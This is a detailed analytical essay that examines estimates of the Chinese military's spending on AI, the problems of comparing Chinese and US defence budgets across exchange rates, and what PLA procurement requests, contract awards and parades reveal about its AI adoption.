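China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the latest year for which CSET had a breakdown, 41 per cent of the budget went on equipment. Fedasiuk and colleagues assumed the share was the same in 2021, which put equipment spending at about $86 billion. They then took 1.9 per cent of that, or $1.6 billion.

The contract prices played no part in this calculation. Only 205 of the 343 AI contracts listed one. The cheapest was a $1,300 alarm system, the most expensive was a $3 million platform for managing drone data, and the average was about $240,000. (An endnote gives their total value as 3.5 billion yuan, which must be a slip for about 350 million. A reader who converted the printed figure would get roughly $500 million instead of $49 million.)

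If the 138 contracts without prices cost as much on average as those with prices, all 343 would come to about $82 million, or $123 million over a full year. CSET's estimate of $1.6 billion is thirteen times as large, so most of it is an inference about purchases the researchers could not see.

### Which way the errors run

Fedasiuk and colleagues call their estimate a floor and expect the true figure to be higher. They argue that AI is an emerging technology, so more of the money goes into research than into finished products, and that the PLA probably keeps its most expensive AI projects secret. They also cite the Pentagon's view that China's published budget omits several kinds of military spending.

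China's equipment budget covers research as well as purchases, so the $86 billion already includes much of the research spending. Research would raise the estimate only if AI takes a larger share of research than of public contracts, or if the research money comes from outside the defence budget. Both are likely but not certain.

A bigger problem is that the 1.9 per cent is a share of the number of contracts, but CSET applied it to spending. Suppose the PLA awards 1,000 contracts, of which 19 are for AI and cost $240,000 each. If the other 981 cost $1 million on average, because a few are for aircraft, AI accounts for about 0.5 per cent of spending, or about $400 million of the $86 billion. If they cost $100,000 on average, because most are for items like ball bearings, AI accounts for 4.4 per cent, or $3.8 billion.

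The first case is closer to how armed forces spend. Ships, aircraft and missiles take up a large part of any equipment budget, and a single warship can cost as much as thousands of AI contracts of this size. Using the share of contracts therefore probably made CSET's estimate too high, unless the PLA also has secret AI programmes on a similar scale.

Many contract awards appear to be missing from the public record. Confidential and secret notices made up 52 per cent of the published statements of what the PLA and its suppliers needed, but only 12 per cent of contract awards, most likely because buyers seldom announce the contracts that follow from secret requirements. Secrecy certainly hides AI spending, but AI's share is not necessarily higher among secret contracts than public ones. The PLA also keeps much of its spending on submarines and nuclear missiles secret, and those programmes would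 lower AI's share of the hidden total. Researchers could test part of this by searching the titles of the classified notices for the same terms.

The mix of buyers probably made the estimate too low. The PLA's five service branches at the time (the army, navy, air force, Rocket Force and Strategic Support Force) awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts. Most of the rest came from state-owned arms companies, military research institutes and academies. AI accounted for 5 per cent of the service branches' contracts and about 1 per cent of other buyers' contracts. Arms companies buy parts and factory supplies, which the PLA may pay for later in the price of a finished weapon, so the 5 per cent figure is arguably a better guide to what the forces were buying. AI's share ranged from 3.9 per cent in the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, to 8.5 per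 cent in the army.

The search terms could have caused errors in both directions. Counting weather monitors as AI raises the share, but a search of titles would miss image-recognition software in a radar or missile contract if the title does not mention it.

The 1.9 per cent figure is probably too low for later years. AI has become far more capable since 2020, and China's leaders have repeatedly told the PLA to adopt it faster. In 2024 the PLA also dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had awarded more AI contracts in 2020 than any other service branch.

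The PLA may well have spent more than $1.6 billion on AI in 2020, but calling that figure a "floor" implies a proven minimum, and the contracts establish only $49 million. Fedasiuk and colleagues also describe annual spending as "in the low billions of U.S. dollars", a looser estimate that better fits what their method can show.

### How much the answer depends on the base

If $1.6 billion is 1.9 per cent of total spending, the total is about $84 billion, slightly below CSET's $86 billion because of rounding. Applying the same percentage to a different total changes the estimate a great deal. An analyst could use the $158 billion that the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimated for China's procurement in 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*. SIPRI's figure for all of China's military spending in 2025 is higher,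 at $336 billion. An analyst could also repeat CSET's method with the official 2026 budget, which AFP reported as $276.8 billion.

| AI share | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9%, all public contracts | About $84 billion, implied by CSET's estimate | $1.6 billion |
| 5%, service branches only | About $84 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 1.9% | About $113 billion, or 41% of the 2026 budget | $2.2 billion |
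| 1.9% | $158 billion, the consultancy's procurement figure for 2024 | $3.0 billion |
| 1.9% | $336 billion, SIPRI's total for 2025 | $6.4 billion |

These results are illustrations, not estimates. The last one is the least meaningful, because SIPRI's total includes soldiers' pay, and there is no reason to think that 1.9 per cent of salaries goes on AI. The increase to $2.2 billion comes entirely from growth in the defence budget and reflects no new information about AI. Because every row uses CSET's percentage, an author could choose a high or a low figure and still accurately cite CSET as the source of the percentage.

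### Where the $2.7 billion comes from

The upper figure comes from *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), which checked some much larger claims. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not publish a method, and did not say that the money was for research or came from the government, but commentators often treated it as government research spending. An article in The Hill, for example, contrasted the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend on AI research.

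Acharya and Arnold used the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which list 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) of spending on research and development. They estimated AI's share of basic research at 1 to 3 per cent, using grants from China's main science foundation. For applied research and development, they read the funding calls for a group of national programmes with 594 sub-projects, of which 22 were about AI under a strict definition and 85 under a generous one. Many of the projects that met only the generous definition would probably spend most of their money on robots or other hardware, so the researchers used a range of 3 to 10 per cent. These shares gave an estimate of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for civilian AI research.

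The military estimate required more guesswork. The finance ministry did not explain another 308.8 billion yuan of science spending in its accounts. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, although they thought this highly unlikely. They then assumed that about 60 per cent of it paid for research and development, following a 2014 study by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, and that AI accounted for between 1 and 10 per cent of that. They estimated $300 million to $2.7 billion, with "very low certainty". The true figure could be below $300 million, because even the low estimate counts all the unexplained spending as military.

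SIPRI's figure for military research outside the defence budget appears to start from the same numbers for 2011 that Sun and Cao used. Any similarity between the two institutes' estimates of Chinese military research is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Acharya and Arnold estimated China's total spending on civilian and military AI research at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, which they summarized as "a few billion dollars", with low to moderate confidence. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions a year, because that would have been a very large share of all government-reported research spending. This conclusion is much more robust than the estimate, since doubling every AI share they used would have raised the top of their range to only about $17 billion.

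They also looked at China's *guidance funds*, state-backed venture capital funds whose announcements often led people to overstate Chinese AI spending. They found 48 funds that might plausibly invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. But guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, which would leave these 48 with about $209 billion. If the funds invested a fifth of that each year, which would be unusually fast, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018. On generous assumptions, only $2 billion to $8 billion of that would have gone to AI businesses, and most of this smaller amount would not have paid for research. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) also found it unclear how much of the money in China's announcements the government was actually spending, or on what.

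The Next Web's *Why China’s ‘military AI budget’ is irrelevant* (2019) objected that such estimates are irrelevant because "all AI is military AI". The PLA can adopt civilian software that it did not pay to develop, so its spending understates the technology available to it, but the same is true of every other army with a large domestic technology industry. Counting all AI as military would also make it impossible to tell what a government had chosen to spend on its armed forces.

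The $2.7 billion is a poor upper limit for the estimate in *Harnessed Lightning* because it covers research paid for from China's science budget in 2018, while the $1.6 billion covers equipment paid for from the defence budget. If SIPRI is right to treat the research money as additional to the defence budget, the two figures measure different spending and should be added together. The total could then be as much as $4.3 billion, even if $1.6 billion were exactly right for equipment. Acharya and Arnold also warned that the separate figures behind their total "should not be cited on their own".

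Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless used the range to suggest that the PLA's AI spending was "likely on par with that of the U.S. military". The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat* reported that the two militaries appeared to be spending about the same. The Chinese estimate is a minimum, so it cannot show that spending is equal, because the PLA's true figure could be far higher. The comparison also depends on whether the U.S. figure includes drones and autonomous systems, as CSET's Chinese figure does.

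### Contracts since 2020

The newest total based on contracts comes from another CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 contracts with a listed price were worth $535.5 million in total. They do not claim that these contracts are representative of the PLA's AI purchases or use them to estimate its total AI spending.

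Some of the growth in AI-related awards between the two CSET studies is probably real, but some must come from a wider search, and the published figures do not show how much. From May to December 2024 there were 1,249 awards with a known value of $183.2 million, compared with 343 awards and $49 million in a similar period of 2020. Both the number and the value were more than three and a half times as high, while the average price barely changed. For the 2024 figures, McFaul and colleagues used a much longer list of search terms, which included "virtual reality" and "Internet of Things", and a language model helped to classify the notices. They also counted specialized chips and data labelling.

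Comparisons within the newer study are more reliable because the method stayed the same. The known value of AI-related awards was 12.5 per cent higher in May to December 2024 than in the same months of 2023. The number of awards rose by 20 per cent, from 1,039 to 1,249, although the study gives the increase as 16 per cent. Both grew faster than China's defence budget, which has been rising by about 7 per cent a year. The comparison leaves out January to April because some contracts from those months of 2023 are missing.

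These figures cannot update the 1.9 per cent, because McFaul and colleagues do not report how many contracts the PLA awarded in total in those two years. They say only that the AI-related notices were a small fraction of all the procurement documents published. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) covers the same two years but examines requests for proposals, which show what the PLA wanted to buy, not what it paid. A new estimate would need the value of both the AI contracts and all public contracts from those years. Researchers could then calculate AI's share of that spending directly, though they would still have to guess at the secret contracts.

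## Comparing Chinese and American spending

According to SIPRI, the United States spent almost three times as much on its armed forces in 2025 as China did, but a study from December 2026 estimates that China spends slightly more on weapons. Both could be correct, because SIPRI counts whole military budgets at market exchange rates, while the study counts only equipment and values it at what the United States would pay. Such choices help explain why estimates of China's total military spending range from about a third to 96 per cent of the American figure.

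### One drone at four exchange rates

The market exchange rate is the price of a dollar in yuan on currency markets. *Purchasing power parity* (PPP) is the exchange rate at which a set of goods would cost the same in both countries. For a single product, it is the price in yuan divided by the price in dollars.

If a reconnaissance drone costs 680,000 yuan in China and an equivalent one costs $200,000 in America, the purchasing power parity (PPP) rate for that drone is 3.4 yuan per dollar (680,000 ÷ 200,000). Analysts rarely have matching prices for military goods, so they use broader rates. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) gives a market rate of 6.8 for 2017, and PPP rates, taken from World Bank price surveys, of 4.2 for the whole economy and 9.3 for machinery and equipment.

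| Rate | Yuan per dollar | Chinese drone in dollars | American drone in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 6.8 | $100,000 | 1,360,000 |
| PPP, whole economy | 4.2 | $162,000 | 840,000 |
| PPP, machinery and equipment | 9.3 | $73,000 | 1,860,000 |
| PPP, this drone | 3.4 | $200,000 | 680,000 |

An order for 1,000 of the Chinese drones comes to $100 million at the market rate, which would buy only 500 drones in America. From the same Chinese invoice, one analyst could value each drone at $73,000 and another at $200,000 without either making an arithmetic error.

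### Soldiers, airframes and imported chips

Pay is the type of military spending best suited to conversion at purchasing power parity (PPP), because an army hires at home and its soldiers spend most of their wages at local prices. Fravel and colleagues compare an American sergeant who earns about $2,730 a month with a Chinese one who earns about 7,300 yuan, which gives a rate of 2.7 yuan per dollar. At the market rate, the Chinese sergeant seems to cost only about $1,014. The comparison assumes that the two sergeants do the same job, but American sergeants do many tasks that the PLA gives to officers.

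The price of simple hardware, such as a plastic airframe or a uniform, also follows local costs, because it consists mostly of local labour and materials. An imported chip has a world price. Suppose that 272,000 yuan of the drone's price pays for foreign chips and a camera sensor. That is $40,000 at the market rate, about what an American manufacturer would pay. At the whole-economy PPP rate, the same parts come to $65,000, which overstates spending by $25,000. Using PPP only for the rest of the drone gives a total of $137,000 instead of $162,000.

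China's equipment rate of 9.3 is less favourable than the market rate, even though China is the world's largest manufacturer. Fravel and colleagues explain that Chinese factories depend on imported machine tools and components, and that tariffs, sanctions and the cost of mastering new technology raise prices further. The World Bank has found the same pattern in every survey since 2005.

But the World Bank does not survey the prices of weapons such as destroyers. Yerger, Hodgins and Ma (2024), in *Estimating Foreign Military Investment*, a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, matched four Chinese weapons with American ones and found rates between 2.15 and 3.91 yuan per dollar. Their evidence is thin, because the price of the Chinese air-defence battery seems to come from a report of a possible sale to Pakistan, and they compare a Chinese destroyer and a larger Chinese cruiser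 with the same class of American ship. Even so, all four rates are so far below 9.3 that 9.3 is probably too high for weapons China makes itself. Yerger and colleagues use 4.78 for equipment as a whole.

Spending on small drones is hard to compare. Companies trade them worldwide, which would normally favour using the market exchange rate, but American law bars the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones, so it pays more for drones made elsewhere.

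### The $158 billion estimate

The December study comes from the consultancy Long Term Strategy Group, which shared it exclusively with CBS News. According to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026), the group estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The group estimated that China took the lead in 2022, when the gap was about $3 billion. Neither The Jerusalem Post nor Noude (2026), in *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements*, names a sponsor for the study.

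According to ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026), Jackie Deal, the group's founder, said the group estimated what comparable systems would cost the United States instead of converting Chinese spending into dollars. This method requires an estimate of how many weapons China acquires. Noude reports that Deal points to satellite images of a Chengdu aircraft plant that expanded between 2019 and 2024, probably to mass-produce the J-20 stealth fighter. The expansion shows that China could build more fighters, but not how many it built.

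American analysts used a similar method for Soviet forces during the Cold War. *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (Beaver, 2024) finds that today's debates about estimating Chinese spending closely mirror those about Soviet spending.

Deal offered the method to answer critics who say such studies inflate China's strength. It avoids the errors of a single PPP rate, but pricing a Chinese weapon at its American cost is equivalent to using a separate PPP rate for each weapon, as in the last row of the drone table. China's official equipment budget for 2024 was roughly 700 billion yuan. If 35 per cent of that went to research, a share that Yerger and colleagues borrow from the American budget, about 455 billion yuan remained for purchases. Converting that to the estimated $158 billion requires a rate of about 2.9 yuan per dollar, unless China also bought weapons with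 money from outside the budget. The average rate for the four matched weapons was 3.1, so the estimate is plausible, but much of it reflects American prices.

The $6 billion gap is about 4 per cent of either country's total, so an average pricing error of that size in the consultancy's study would erase China's lead. This method is not precise enough to resolve a gap this small. When Yerger and colleagues changed only the rate for domestically made equipment, their estimate of China's whole military budget rose from about $500 billion to $540 billion with the average rate for the four weapons, and to $590 billion with the lowest rate.

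Using American prices also favours China in the comparison. Suppose a drone costs the same as before in each country, and a jet engine costs 50 million yuan in China and $5 million in America.

| Buyer | Drones | Engines | Cost at American prices | Cost at Chinese prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,000 | 20 | $300 million | 1.68 billion yuan |
| United States | 400 | 40 | $280 million | 2.27 billion yuan |

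China buys 7 per cent more equipment than the United States when both are measured at American prices, but the United States buys 35 per cent more than China at Chinese prices. This is because each country tends to buy more of what it can make cheaply, and those purchases look expensive at the other country's prices. The study therefore supports the claim that the two countries buy roughly similar amounts of equipment each year, but not that China buys more. Its finding that Chinese purchases have grown faster is somewhat more reliable, because an error that recurs every year affects the trend less than the total.

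Comparing procurement alone also leaves out weapons development, pay, training and maintenance. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $384.3 billion for developing and buying weapons, of which $205.2 billion, or 53 per cent, was for procurement, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* (2025). CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, urged the government to cut runaway research spending on mature weapons and put more emphasis on procurement.

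A country's arsenal also depends on what it bought in earlier years. Suppose one country buys $150 billion of equipment every year for 20 years, while another's purchases rise steadily from $30 billion to $158 billion. The second country spends more in the final year, but it has bought about $1.9 trillion in all, compared with the first country's $3 trillion. Earlier purchases matter greatly for warships, which serve for decades, but less for small drones, which armies lose or replace within months. Yearly spending is therefore a better guide to a drone force than to a navy.

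### The dispute over $700 billion

The highest prominent estimate of China's total military spending comes from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Newsweek's *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending* reports that AEI put the buying power of China's 2022 military budget at $711 billion, compared with $742 billion for the United States. Mackenzie Eaglen, who produced the estimate, adjusted for Chinese labour costs and purchasing power, according to The Bulwark's *China’s Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*, and added spending that the official budget omits.

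SIPRI's estimate for the same year was $292 billion. Converting that at the whole-economy PPP rate, which multiplies China's spending by 1.6, gives only about $470 billion. AEI must therefore have used a higher multiplier, counted much more spending than SIPRI, or both. AEI published its figure in April 2024, but Senator Dan Sullivan had already said in September 2023 that China's spending was probably close to $700 billion.

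Fravel and colleagues replied with their own estimate for 2024. They started with the official budget and added the military costs that China pays from other accounts. They divided the official budget into personnel, operations and equipment and gave each a different PPP rate. For personnel, they averaged the rate for military pay with one for consumer goods. For operations, they combined two PPP rates with the market exchange rate, which they used for items such as fuel. For equipment, they used the World Bank's machinery rate.

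| Chinese spending, 2024 | Billion yuan | $ billion, market rate | $ billion, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 1,670.0 | 232.0 | 321.0 |
| People's Armed Police | 183.7 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| Coast guard | 19.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Construction | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Pensions and family support | 267.2 | 37.1 | 79.2 |
| Additional research | 250.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Total | 2,396 | 333 | 471 |

Finally, they counted similar items for the United States. They added $369 billion for the Department of Veterans Affairs and $14 billion for the Coast Guard to the Pentagon's $846 billion, for a total of $1,229 billion. Including the rest of the Department of Homeland Security raises the total to $1,319 billion. China's $471 billion is 36 to 38 per cent of these totals. Newer World Bank prices later raised the Chinese figure only slightly, to $474 billion.

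The strongest part of the reply is its argument that comparisons should cover the same categories of spending. Fravel and colleagues cite a 2020 Heritage Foundation study that subtracted research spending from the American budget, then compared the result with a Chinese total that included extra research spending. An error like that makes China's spending look larger relative to America's, whatever exchange rate is used.

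But some of their other choices probably make China look weaker. Converting the roughly 700 billion yuan of equipment spending at 4.78 yuan to the dollar instead of 9.3 would add about $71 billion. They also convert the additional research spending at the market rate, although much of it pays Chinese scientists. Using the whole-economy PPP rate for that spending would add another $25 billion. Together, the two changes would raise China's total to about $567 billion, or 43 to 46 per cent of the American total.

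Spending on veterans makes an even bigger difference to the comparison. Veterans' healthcare and benefits are a cost of having an army, but much of the money pays for past service and adds little to present strength. Excluding the US veterans' department and Chinese pensions and family support, the original estimate becomes $392 billion for China and $860 billion for the United States, which puts Chinese spending at 46 per cent of American spending. Including the changes to equipment and research raises that share to 57 per cent.

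That is close to the estimate by the economist Peter Robertson, who calculated a PPP rate for military spending. His figures for 2021, in the Quincy Institute's *Reality Check*, are $476 billion for China and $806 billion for the United States, which puts Chinese spending at 59 per cent of American spending. Yerger and colleagues reached 66 per cent for 2020. Almost any estimate between a third and two-thirds is defensible, but AEI's 96 per cent is much harder to justify.

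Most of this disagreement comes from currency conversion rather than secret spending. Yerger and colleagues attribute 55 per cent of their $500 billion to their choice of exchange rate and only 8 per cent to their additions for research. Their research figure, 262 billion yuan, is also close to the 250.5 billion that Fravel and colleagues use for a later year.

Fravel and colleagues also argue that China has fewer modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than a country spending nearly $700 billion a year should have. This is useful evidence that China has not spent at that level for decades, but weaker evidence about any one year, because a country whose budget had risen recently would not yet have the arsenal to match.

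### Whether the two militaries spend the same on AI

In 2021, CSET suggested that the two militaries' AI spending was probably on par. *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, an opinion article by a member of the CSET team, put this more firmly, stating that the countries "spend roughly the same amount on military AI". CSET estimated China's spending at more than $1.6 billion a year, based on contracts from 2020.

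Later American requests can seem to confirm or refute the claim. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request for fiscal 2024 is close to the $1.6 billion estimate for China, but it excludes drones as such, while vehicles made up 35 per cent of CSET's Chinese AI contracts. Removing the same share from the Chinese estimate leaves about $1 billion, assuming that vehicle contracts cost as much on average as the others.

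By contrast, the $13.4 billion U.S. request for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 suggests that the United States spends more, since it is more than eight times CSET's figure. But the request covers a broader range of spending and came five years after the Chinese contracts. To match it, Chinese spending on the same things would have had to grow more than eightfold. The known value of the Chinese AI contracts that CSET found rose less than fourfold between 2020 and 2024, even with a wider search. The $53.6 billion request for fiscal 2027, most of which Congress seems unlikely to provide, would widen the gap.

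Even the original claim depends on which exchange rate is used. At the whole-economy PPP rate, $1.6 billion of Chinese spending becomes about $2.6 billion. That rate might be fair for programmers' salaries, but it would overstate the cost of the American-designed processors that CSET found in Chinese suppliers' products.

The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that the two militaries spend equally today. The United States may well spend more, but nobody has published a Chinese figure for the same years and categories, so this can't be confirmed. For 2020, the evidence supports only the looser claim that both militaries probably spent in the low billions.

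### Costs in other people's accounts

China's policy of military-civil fusion moves some of the cost of a weapon out of the defence budget. More than 60 per cent of the 273 AI suppliers in CSET's study were private companies. The CSET researcher wrote that private companies that contribute to military modernization can receive research subsidies and tax breaks. The subsidies may appear in the accounts of a science ministry or a city, and the tax breaks may not be recorded as spending at all.

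Suppose a Chinese company spends 50 million yuan on navigation software for drones. A city government pays 20 million of this, and the company recovers the other 30 million by selling drones to farmers. The PLA then buys 100 drones with the software at 680,000 yuan each, so its accounts show 68 million yuan. With the city's 20 million, which those accounts omit, the Chinese state has spent 88 million. A purely military programme would have cost 118 million, because the state would also have had to pay the 30 million recovered from farmers. An estimate that adds the full 50 million to China's military budget therefore counts 30 million that the state saved because China has a large commercial drone industry.

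University research is similarly hard to compare. Yerger and colleagues estimate that Chinese universities do about 105 billion yuan of defence research a year. They count as defence half of all research at the universities that an Australian tracker rates as very high risk, partly because the Harbin Institute of Technology spent 52 per cent of its research budget on defence in 2018. Some American universities have similar shares. The Pentagon paid for 56 per cent of research at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2022, but that money is already in the American defence budget. If the PLA also pays for some Chinese university research from its own budget, the estimate counts that money twice.

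In the United States, private investors bear more of the cost. Companies such as Anduril can develop drones with investors' money before the Pentagon orders any. The Pentagon pays for access to commercial AI models, while investors and other customers cover most of the development cost. Even if the investors lose money, the military may still be able to use the product.

Chinese government funds invested roughly $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a Stanford University estimate reported by ChinaTechNews. That averages less than $8 billion a year. Much of it presumably went to civilian products, and the funds may get some of the money back. In a post urging Congress to approve his military budget, President Trump claimed that China spends more than $4 trillion on its military, "including Subsidies". That would be about twelve times SIPRI's estimate for 2025, and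 he gave no method in the post.

The China Defense Spending Transparency Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2023, would have built a similar imbalance into official estimates. According to Fravel and colleagues, the draft called for counting military-civil fusion in China without counting an American equivalent, and for considering defence spending by Chinese state companies but not by American industry. Leaving out civilian money on both sides is more consistent, but it can still miss more of the American effort, because American investors pay for some work that the state would fund in China.

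## What the PLA is asking for, buying and able to field

The PLA is trying out AI for almost every step of finding and tracking targets, and Chinese factories could probably build small drones faster than any other country's. Procurement notices and industrial data are better evidence for these points than spending estimates. There is much less public evidence that PLA units already have AI systems that would work in battle.

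### What the PLA asks for

A *request for proposal* (RFP) is a published notice in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites suppliers to offer it. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these with keywords and a language model, as in CSET's earlier study of contract awards, then read a large share of them and checked the model's translations against the original Chinese.

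This first study counted a notice as AI-related if it might involve AI software, hardware that could contain or run it, or data collection. It excluded most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites, so it is a poor guide to how many drones the PLA wants. It also didn't count requests by function, because many served several purposes or gave too little detail, so its account of which functions recur is an expert impression.

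Many of the requests were for decision support. Some were for software that would read news and social media to predict unrest or political tension abroad, and others were for tools to help commanders plan operations. Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles (320 kilometres), over twice the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. Chinese state television has claimed that a single operator controlled more drones than this in tests, but keeping control at that distance while an enemy jams the signal is much harder.

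The PLA also wants to fuse data from different sensors. Some requests were for software to sharpen a weak signal from a single sensor. More ambitious ones were for combining data from drone cameras, thermal imagers and satellites, including foreign-owned satellites, to follow several moving objects at once. Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few were for assessing damage after a strike. Damage assessment also gets little attention in PLA-linked journals, so the gap in the PLA's interest is probably real.

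For use at sea, the PLA asked for software to recognize submarines from sonar, improve the homing of torpedoes and build 3D images of small underwater objects. It also wanted to map underwater noise, salt content and temperature. Changes in water temperature bend sound, which can hide a submarine from sonar, and software needs a record of normal noise to detect unusual sounds. Probasco and colleagues interpret these requests as an effort to counter the American advantage in submarines, which is plausible, though the ocean data would also help with weather forecasts and fishing. The requests for basic measurements also suggest that the PLA was still collecting the data its detection software would need.

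Other requests had little to do with weapons. One was for a system to make deepfakes from a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages, and another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. A third was for a security system with more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. The 9,000 requests include these, so the total does not measure AI weaponry alone.

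Many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver, and most budgets were fairly small. None of the requests was for a major weapon system. Six months may be enough to adapt existing software to a new sensor, but not to develop and properly test a new weapon. The researchers think many of the purchases were trials, which fits the short deadlines. Quick trials are useful to an army that doesn't yet know what works, if it then buys the successful products in quantity.

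A request doesn't prove that anyone answered it, that the product worked or that soldiers use it. It can be evidence of a weakness, since armies mostly ask for things they lack. The collection leaves out secret requests, and its 9,000 notices may represent fewer than 9,000 purchases because it includes both early announcements of plans to buy and formal tenders. The notices are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents, so other researchers can't easily check their reading. That matters most for the requests about space, where the Chinese word for "target" can mean just an object and "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbital calculations.

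### Who wins the contracts

An award is better evidence than a request because a named supplier has agreed to provide something. CSET's 2025 study of 2,857 AI-related awards covers the same two years. At least 3,789 organizations bid, and 1,560 won an award. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more contracts.

| Type of supplier | Known value of contracts | Average contract |
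|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned companies received 63 per cent of the known contract value in the table. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), which makes radars, command systems and drone-swarm software, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company. The Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry, won 114 between them.

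The 243 companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and one for decision support. Some of the companies have closer links to the state than they report, but the group's success suggests that the PLA can get AI from outside its traditional suppliers, at least in small amounts.

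It is harder to tell how open the competition is. Among organizations that had won at least twice, McFaul and colleagues found that all three groups won just over 60 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and took this as a challenge to the idea that state companies face little competition. But those rates leave out more than 2,200 bidders that won nothing. If most of those were small private companies, the win rate for newcomers is much lower. The notices also name only the three most competitive bidders, so other losing bidders are missing from the data.

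The larger contracts probably matter more to what the PLA can field. State companies still dominate major weapons, with at least one exception. Sichuan Tengden, which a former state aircraft designer founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete combat drone, the TB-001.

### DeepSeek models and Nvidia chips

In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records for an investigation that Calcalist also published as *China's next-generation weapons*. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Only one mentioned Qwen, the rival model from Alibaba.

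These tenders are weaker evidence about DeepSeek than about the PLA. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models, so a contractor could build one into a military product without telling the company. But a US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to the reporters' questions.

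The state arms company Norinco has shown the P60, a support vehicle that uses DeepSeek and that the company says can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison is odd because planners working at that rate would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, too little for serious planning. Even if the system is that fast, the claim doesn't show that its assessments are good.

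About two dozen of the tenders and patents concerned drones that recognize and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. A November 2024 tender was for robot dogs to scout in a group and clear explosives. The reporters couldn't establish whether anyone had supplied the robots.

Chinese military research has relied on American hardware. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the Seven Sons and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022, but the documents don't show when the chips arrived. Nvidia said that small numbers of old, second-hand chips don't enable anything new.

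Patents are a delayed measure because laboratories file them after doing the work, often on machines they have owned for years. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed several hundred tenders and found that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claim to rely only on Chinese hardware. Export controls affect research more directly than they affect drones in the field. The A100 is a data-centre chip used to train large models, while drones can run trained models on much smaller, cheaper computers, such as the Nvidia modules in Russia's Lancet.

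### On parade and in service

China displayed uncrewed weapons prominently at its parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, which marked the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Trucks carried stealthy jet drones, including the GJ-11 attack drone and several designs apparently meant to fly with crewed fighters. Other uncrewed systems included boats, very large torpedo-shaped submarines, armed ground vehicles and four-legged robots that Chinese media call "wolves". The PLA also showed lasers and microwave weapons for shooting down drones.

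Before the parade, a Chinese general said that the equipment came from weapons in active service. That could be true of a drone even if the military had only two, both in a single trial unit. The drones crossed the square on trucks, so spectators could see their shape and size, but not how far they fly, what their software can do or how many exist. Experts in Euronews' *AI is the key to global power status* (2026) said that the extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite such displays.

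The GJ-11 appeared in the October 2019 parade. According to Rzeczpospolita, it was in service by November 2026, and a naval version, the GJ-21, had taken off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan*. If that account is right, the aircraft shown in 2019 did enter service, but only several years later. Some of the aircraft in the 2025 parade may take as long.

There is stronger evidence that the TB-001 is in regular use, because the Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan, where other countries' forces can watch it. Those flights show that the PLA can operate a large drone far from base. They aren't strong evidence of autonomy, since a ground crew could be controlling the drone by satellite.

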